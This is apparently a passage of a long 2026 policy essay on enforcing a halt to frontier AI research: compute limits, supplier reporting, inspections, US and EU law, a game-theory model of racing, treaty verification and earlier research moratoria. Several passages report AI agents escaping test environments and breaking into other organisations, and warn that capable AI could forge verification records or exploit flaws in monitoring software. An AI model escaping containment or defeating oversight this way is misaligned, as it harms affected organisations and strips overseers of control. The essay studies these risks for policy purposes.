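Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use for frontier training, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A government can therefore start tracing chips from sales records. The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips to many countries, but a sale from one American company to another needs no licence, so a complete register would require a new duty on sellers to report their sales. This would be simple for new chips, but older ones would be harder to trace, especially if their owners had resold them.

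Electricity use would help officials find large training runs. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 29,000 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 33,000 American homes, and a company can't get a connection that large without asking the grid operator. Reaching the US bill's limit of 10^25 in the same time would take 2,900 chips, which would cost about $90 million and draw 4 megawatts. A large hospital or factory can use that much power, so officials would depend on records of the chips instead.

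Much useful research happens far below this level. One eight-chip server can perform 10^21 operations in under four days, which is enough to test a new training method. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would start monitoring at ten times that number. Retraining an existing open-weight model may also take very little compute. A government could therefore enforce a compute limit perfectly while researchers developed better methods in places it had no reason to monitor.

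### Reports from suppliers

The US and the EU have both relied on companies to report their own large training runs. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10^26 operations and owners to report large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the EU, a developer that plans to sell a model there must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations.

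ControlAI's draft would add a check by requiring designated suppliers of computing power to report regularly to the Home Secretary. Each report would give the supplier's total capacity, the share going to each large customer and any major change since the last report.

The draft defines a large customer by its share of the supplier's capacity. If the regulations set that share at 5 percent, a supplier with a million chips would not have to name a customer using 29,000 of them, enough for a frontier training run. A supplier with 1,000 chips would have to name a customer using 60. The Home Secretary could ask the larger supplier for its full customer register, but would need some reason to do so. A threshold set as a fixed number of chips would work better. Officials would also have to combine the suppliers' returns, since each supplier knows only what a customer rents from it.

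Companies that own their data centres count as suppliers under the draft, because they control computing power. But such a company's register would mostly list its own use, with its own account of what the chips were for. Even an independent supplier usually doesn't know what a customer's chips compute, only how many the customer uses and for how long. Inspectors could use the returns to decide where to go, but they would have to find out for themselves what the chips were computing.

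### Inspectors and insiders

ControlAI's draft would let inspectors visit developers with monitoring duties and regulated suppliers without suspecting an offence. To visit anyone else, they would need reasonable grounds to suspect one. The draft does not require a warrant for either kind of visit. American inspectors would usually need one if the owner refused to let them in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court required warrants for workplace safety inspections, but allowed them to be based on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence against the particular business. Congress could set up AI inspections on the same terms.

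Giving inspectors access to companies may be easier than finding inspectors who can read training code. The EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when its new powers began in August, according to The Next Web. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that companies deal with it voluntarily and it has no statutory power. Sobel, who introduced the UK bill, chairs that committee. ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, so ministers could perhaps give the institute enforcement powers.

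Colleagues often know about small experiments that would not show up in a supplier's report. ControlAI would give them anonymous channels to law enforcement, and immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It would also make retaliation a crime. Someone who had taken part in an offence could reduce their liability by reporting others before investigators came to them.

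The main federal proposal in the US, the Great American AI Act, has weaker whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. A ban would close much of that gap, because the dangerous research would itself be illegal. Insiders would still be little help if only a few people knew about a project and all of them believed in it.

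### Ordering a stop

The US government has already forced a company to take frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

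The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power in June. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on similar grounds. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick later withdrew the controls, so the courts may never settle the question.

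The letter left a large gap as a way to halt research, because it controlled access to two finished models and Anthropic's American staff could have carried on training their successors. Requiring licences for foreign staff might have slowed research more, but on 26 June Lutnick exempted those staff for Mythos.

A bipartisan bill from July would give the Department of Homeland Security clearer authority to order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That authority would be useful against a dangerous model but would not obviously cover the research that leads to one.

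Campaigners are also asking judges to order a halt. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Three days later California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A judge who accepted California's case could plausibly order OpenAI to test more safely. Ordering five companies to stop research that no statute forbids would be a much bigger step.

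### Seizing and destroying models

American regulators have made companies delete models before. A 2021 Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The destruction order in ControlAI's draft would cover every copy, derivative and backup of a convicted developer's models. Before a conviction, the Home Secretary could issue a preservation notice forbidding the company to delete the evidence. A dangerous model might therefore remain on its developer's servers, unused, until the trial ended.

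Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been destroyed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the developer has published the weights, destroying its own copies achieves almost nothing. Chips are much easier to seize. Without thousands of them, a stolen copy is hard to improve by large-scale training, though it can still run on far fewer.

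### What Europe can already do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, but it cannot order a developer to stop training.

In the first test, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after their agents had broken into other organisations. The office had already found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, but formal investigations could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently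 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that was being tested. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an accidental escape.

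Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company starts using a system internally, even if the company never sells it. That reading would cover an agent that did a laboratory's everyday programming, but it would be less useful for regulating a model that had only been tested. If the exemption is as wide as the companies would like, the EU can regulate products but has little control over the research a halt would target.

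### The strongest state laws

California, New York and Illinois have the strictest US state laws on frontier AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have very similar requirements, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

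Bullock thinks these laws are an important foundation but easy to satisfy on paper. Elon Musk's company xAI meets California's requirements with a plan that describes its precautions only in general terms. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. Penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation in California. Even OpenAI asked California for more regulation after the July attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

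The laws' own sponsors don't regard them as enough. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace because AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

| Government | Information it can demand | Power to test models | Power to stop sale or use | Power to stop research |
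|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents and answers to questions | Yes | Yes, within the EU | None |
| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports | None | None without a court order | None without a court order |
| Illinois | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Only through auditors the company hires | None without a court order | None without a court order |
| US federal government | No general duty on developers | Voluntary | Export-control letters, on disputed authority | Untested |
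| UK | No general duty on developers | Voluntary | No power to block a release in advance | None |

### Could Congress override the states?

A valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress has not yet pre-empted the state laws on frontier AI. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The privacy group EPIC replies that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but a court might find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an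 existing federal law.

The Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, but not laws on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would therefore block a state ban on research but might allow a ban on selling the resulting system.

Bullock doubts that states could rely on this distinction. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. Courts might block a ban on selling an AI model for the same reason if a developer could comply only by training the model differently. Bullock worries more that the draft would also block stronger state laws from 2027 through 2029. Democrats will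 control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a possible opening for a federal standard.

Even without pre-emption, a state research ban would have limited reach, because a company could move its laboratory from California to Texas. A ban on selling to Californians, however, would still affect the company after it moved.

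### What American courts might block

The most serious constitutional challenge to a federal halt would be over free speech. The government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his code was speech and that the licence rule was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third accepted this but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the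 ban was aimed at what the program did.

By that reasoning, Congress could probably forbid large training runs, because it would be restricting the use of machines, and a strong enough safety case could justify any incidental effect on speech. A deployment ban would raise the newer question of whether people have a right to receive a chatbot's answers, but a law aimed at a system's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one aimed at what it tells people. A ban on publishing or discussing better algorithms would be much closer to *Bernstein*, so research ideas, which are the hardest thing for inspectors to detect, are also the hardest for Congress to restrict.

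The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to raisins that growers had to hand over. A law that made companies surrender lawfully bought chips would probably require compensation too, although confiscation as punishment for a crime normally would not. Owners have a much weaker claim when the government only forbids a use of their property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court refused to compensate a brewer whose property lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol.

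A research ban would mainly prevent future discoveries, which no company owns yet, and companies could keep running existing models in existing data centres. A deployment ban could immediately make a finished model worthless, so its owner would have a stronger claim to compensation, but *Mugler* would still be a serious obstacle.

Inspections raise a related issue because the law can treat trade secrets as property. xAI has sued California over a law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Requiring companies to show the information to inspectors who must keep it confidential would be easier to defend than requiring them to publish it.

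The limits on delegated power mostly affect a president who tries to halt AI without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political importance. An order stopping frontier research under a 2018 export-control law would be an obvious target for a legal challenge on this ground. A deployment order would be somewhat safer, since agencies already regulate many products and exports, but the June letter shows that such an order can also stretch an old law.

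If Congress passed Sanders and Casar's bill, that objection would largely disappear. Congress would still have to give the new department an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law on that ground since 1935. If the bill's definition of superintelligence were unclear, judges would decide for themselves what it meant, because *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended their duty to accept an agency's reasonable reading. They would have much less to decide if the limit were stated as a number of computing operations.

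### Could the companies leave?

If Congress imposed the pause, an American company that wanted to continue abroad could move its code, weights and written methods in hours, and any staff willing to emigrate within months. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown. Congress would have to restrict these exports in advance, because weights can't be recalled once they have left the country.

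Data centres and their grid connections can't move, and building large replacements usually takes a year or more. The company could ship its chips only if the government allowed the export. American rules also cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, Sanders's data centre bill would go further by controlling hardware for large-scale training when it moved between foreign countries or changed hands within one. But these controls would do little to stop the company from renting chips already installed abroad.

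Congress could also forbid Americans to do this research anywhere in the world. It would have to say so explicitly, because US courts presume that a law applies only within the country. Foreign staff at foreign companies could still continue. Banning the sale of the resulting models in the United States would make their work less profitable, which is a good reason to pair a research ban with a deployment ban.

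Britain has much less leverage. It doesn't control the supply of chips, and a company with an American parent may already train its models overseas. Because ControlAI's draft exempts work done wholly abroad, the company would mainly have to persuade its researchers to move to escape the ban. It might keep its British customers too, since it is unclear whether serving them from a foreign data centre would count as doing a "substantial part" of the work in the UK.

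## Could an international ban be verified, and would it hold?

A national ban would not bind laboratories abroad. The usual objection in Washington is that a country that stopped would lose its lead to a rival, nearly always China. Supporters answer that China has as much to fear from superintelligence as the United States does, and that the two could stop together if each could verify that the other had stopped.

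### The rivalry objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, wanted the United States to win the AI race. He co-signed the introduction to that year's AI Action Plan, which described "a race to achieve global dominance". He and his co-signatories expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain economic and military power, which implies that China benefits from every month the United States holds back.

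Trump has sometimes been more open to limits on AI. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But on 19 November he rejected global regulation of AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

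Amodei accepts only a limited slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts his argument in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei fears that Chinese projects would take risks with controlling AI that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects stayed under control, he thinks China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump and opposed even Amodei's limited slowdown.

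### How long is the lead?

On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from general benchmark scores. The gap seems wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published a week before K3.1 Pro's release.

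These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. Bauschard also points out that China could trail on benchmarks and still use AI in more factories. He thinks the lead that matters is in a specific capability, such as launching cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from.

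If the lead is about three months, Amodei's rule allows very little slowing. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on safety. The same share of a three-month lead is about three weeks. Even all three months would be far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei therefore wants to lengthen America's lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He expected this to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese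 state newspaper Global Times.

Companies can catch up by copying stronger models as well as by acquiring chips. In July Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). This weakens the rivalry objection a little, because companies that catch up partly by copying would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, but they did not know how long it would take anyone to get from there to superintelligence. The United States would probably lose its lead quickly, but it is much less certain that China would then build superintelligence soon.

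### Would anyone win the race?

If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first. Bauschard sees a contradiction on this point in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but in discussing China he assumes that the same systems would obey the Chinese government. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which is more likely.

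Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* questions the motives behind the objection, tracing how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. That is a good reason to check the companies' claims, but China might carry on developing AI whatever the companies' motives.

A simple model helps show when the "no winner" reply works. Suppose two states have each promised to hold back, and each scores 0 while both keep the promise. If one state breaks it and races alone, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each state loses *L*. If there is no catastrophe, the racing state gains *G* and the other loses *G*. The racing state's expected score is therefore (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so it does better by racing than by keeping the promise only if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

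If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, the dividing line is about 9 percent. On average, a state that cheats gains 4.5 at a 5 percent risk and loses 12 at a 20 percent risk. At 20 percent, then, it will keep its promise as long as it expects the other state to do the same.

It may not expect that. Suppose that when both states race, the probability of catastrophe rises to *q*, and each is equally likely to win if they avoid one. The expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing then cancel out, so each state's expected payoff is −*qL*.

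| Risk if one races (*p*) | Risk if both race (*q*) | Race alone | Hold back while the other races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −7 | Both race |
| 20% | 25% | −12 | −28 | −25 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 20% | 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Both hold back |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is a stag hunt. The third row is the only one in which a state should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would add so much risk. A very high *p* does not guarantee that holding back is the better choice, because if one state's race would almost certainly destroy both, the other gains little by holding back. It does have a strong reason to make its rival stop, which is why people who consider extinction nearly certain want a worldwide ban.

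Governments would act on their own estimates of the risk, which could differ widely. A government that took *p* from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about AI in general, would cheat if it used the median of 5 percent but not if it used the mean of about 16 percent. A government's values would also affect its choice. One that counted the loss of all future generations might set *L* at 1,000, which would lower the dividing line to about 1 percent.

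Detection can make restraint stable even when the risk looks small. Let *d* be the chance that the other state discovers the cheating in time to stop it, and *F* the penalty for being caught. At a 5 percent risk, cheating is worth 4.5(1 − *d*) − *dF*. If the penalty is 3, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. If the penalty is 9, a one-in-three chance is enough. With no penalty, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain, because a state that is caught loses only what it hoped to gain. False alarms would make restraint harder to sustain, since a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

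### The fullest treaty design

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 provides for both detection and penalties. It would limit the training of new models to 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models above that limit (there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025), but could not spend more than 10^23 operations on training them further. Without that second limit, a developer could download a large open-weight model and keep improving it.

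Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. The draft treats chips in different places as one cluster if their owner links them to work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Members would have 120 days to find, register and gather their clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move any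 AI chips. Private owners could keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

The limits on research would keep the ceilings useful. Without them, methods would steadily improve and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, until even home computers could be dangerous. A sudden advance would give inspectors less warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After another advance of that size, a legal run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 7.2 × 10^24 today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. An entirely new approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips would not stop it. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this kind of research, so governments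 could interview many of them and protect those who reported violations.

Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one seemed to be working toward superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

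The draft has a serious weakness in its governing council, which would have to approve surprise inspections but could act only by consensus. The United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own sites. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies and the inspectors already posted at declared sites, but neither would help much with an undeclared building.

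Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information and has no political support yet. They also foresee leaders suspecting a secret project elsewhere and having to choose between trusting the treaty and leaving it to build superintelligence themselves. In the model, such leaders would move to a different column of the table, because they would no longer believe the other state was holding back.

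### Checking the chips

The most detailed study of how rivals could check on each other is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three monitor chips and three depend on people. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The draft treaty would need to catch much smaller projects, because a run on only 290 H100s could reach its ceiling in 100 days.

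Satellites can help find the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and its power use of about 140 megawatts. The 290 chips would need about 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers, and no image can show what a chip is computing.

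Tracking chips from the factory is easier because few companies make them, but a register would also have to include the chips countries already own. The number of chips missing from the register matters more than the percentage. If a country registered 99 percent of its million chips, the other 10,000 could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, 35 times the treaty's ceiling.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Security features built into a chip, some of which are already common, could record its activity and make the record hard to fake. These records would give inspectors the clearest view, but a government might not trust chips designed by its rival, and owners might have to replace older chips. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand a hostile state to take another two to five years to develop.

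Separate devices could be fitted to existing chips sooner. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner had declared. Another method would use power meters and a small trusted computer that both countries had examined. Inspectors would rerun part of the declared training on that computer to check that the results matched, then use the power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site had done. If the declared work accounted for only 70 percent of it, the owner would have to explain the rest.

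Both methods still have unsolved problems. An owner might design code that passes a partial rerun but does something else the rest of the time. The estimate of total computing must also be quite accurate, since a secret project using 5 percent of a very large site could be well above the treaty's ceiling. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around both chip features and attached devices until there is substantial progress on such problems.

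Until then, inspectors would have to work at the sites. The draft treaty would give them continuing physical access, and they could reach every declared cluster within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. These inspections could begin without new technology. But inspectors who can examine a rival's code might also steal it, so each government would have a reason to restrict what they saw, and a government with something to hide could give the same reason.

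### Checking the people

A large secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened their families. Foreign inspectors could also interview staff today and might find contradictions between their accounts. However, well-prepared staff can lie, and better lie detectors could be abused.

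National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit spies and break into networks without the other side's permission. A government can rely on its own agency's findings but may struggle to convince anyone else. If the United States accused China of running a secret laboratory based on a source it could not name, other members might reasonably hesitate to impose sanctions.

The layers are more useful together. If each of the six had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. An undeclared site, however, would have no inspectors' taps or meters, and its chips might never report to anyone. That would leave the three layers that depend on people, which together would have about a 66 percent chance of catching the project, just above the 60 percent needed in the earlier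 example. These three might also fail together, since a small and loyal staff would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

AI itself could make verification harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI systems working against them. Such a system might find flaws in the monitoring software or forge convincing records. This is a good reason to develop the tools early, while people can still test them against weaker systems. A state that waits until AI is obviously dangerous can't count on verification working by then.

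### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. The three argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggest building data centres away from cities.

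In the model, the threat of sabotage raises both the chance of stopping a cheat and the penalty for cheating. Its great advantage over inspections is that it doesn't require the cheat's consent. But a rival still has to notice the project in time, and would have few of the registers and meters that a treaty provides. A successful attack might destroy a data centre but leave copies of the AI's weights elsewhere. Automated AI research could also turn a project that rivals can tolerate into one that gives its owner a decisive advantage within months, so rivals would be tempted to strike early, on weak evidence, and risk a war between nuclear powers.

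A large lead might make such an attack more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American companies' work if it believed those companies were close to AGI. If so, the longer lead that Amodei wants in order to slow down safely could also persuade China that it had to act soon.

The draft treaty does not avoid this danger entirely. Members could sabotage a project as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable. The important difference is that a suspected state would first have a chance to allow access to its facilities and show that the suspicion was wrong. A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have that chance, and threatening it could be as dangerous as under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's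 plan.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" when he visited the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After three days of talks, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. For example, if AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese systems, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the breach as a deliberate attack.

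The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nothing the governments announced at either meeting would limit the training of more capable models.

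China says it supports safety cooperation but opposes American export controls. Its commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself in the essay by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. China has an obvious interest in buying better chips, but Xiang has identified a real problem with Amodei's plan.

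Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual slowdown. A freeze while Chinese models are about three months behind American ones would keep the two countries fairly close. After several years of successful export controls, the same freeze would lock in a much larger American lead, and China would have less reason to sign. Even an early freeze would favour the United States in one respect, because it has more chips and could run more copies of existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure could help persuade countries to join.

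A deal between the United States and China would not be enough on its own. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, the next most advanced country could catch up with the frontier in a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other country. The Toda Peace Institute proposes giving more countries a say from the start, through a UN process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. More countries might then accept the rules, but a larger body would probably take longer to agree on them.

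Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. The incident channel is a small step of that kind. Registering chips and admitting inspectors would be much harder, because each government would have to show the other where its computing power is. Neither government has publicly offered to do so.

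## What do earlier halts to research show?

Scientists and governments have halted promising research before. These halts lasted from months to decades, and most lacked inspections like those in the draft AI treaty. Several covered work that nobody had done yet, as a ban on superintelligence would.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain carrying new genes might spread among people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they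 were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The request had no legal force and no inspectors, yet scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The halt lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and many experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed controls but passed none. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants, and private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily,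 according to Imperiale and Casadevall's *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025).

Commercial interests appeared almost at once. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, writes that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. A University of California team broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin that followed. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the technology once companies were competing.

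The dangers turned out to be much smaller than many had feared, and the NIH loosened its rules. Researchers could learn this safely because they worked with weakened bacteria. AI developers have no comparable way to contain a superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment despite being much less capable than a superintelligence would be. Developers can study weaker models first, but the results might not apply to a system that could detect that it was being tested.

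### Cloning and gene-edited babies

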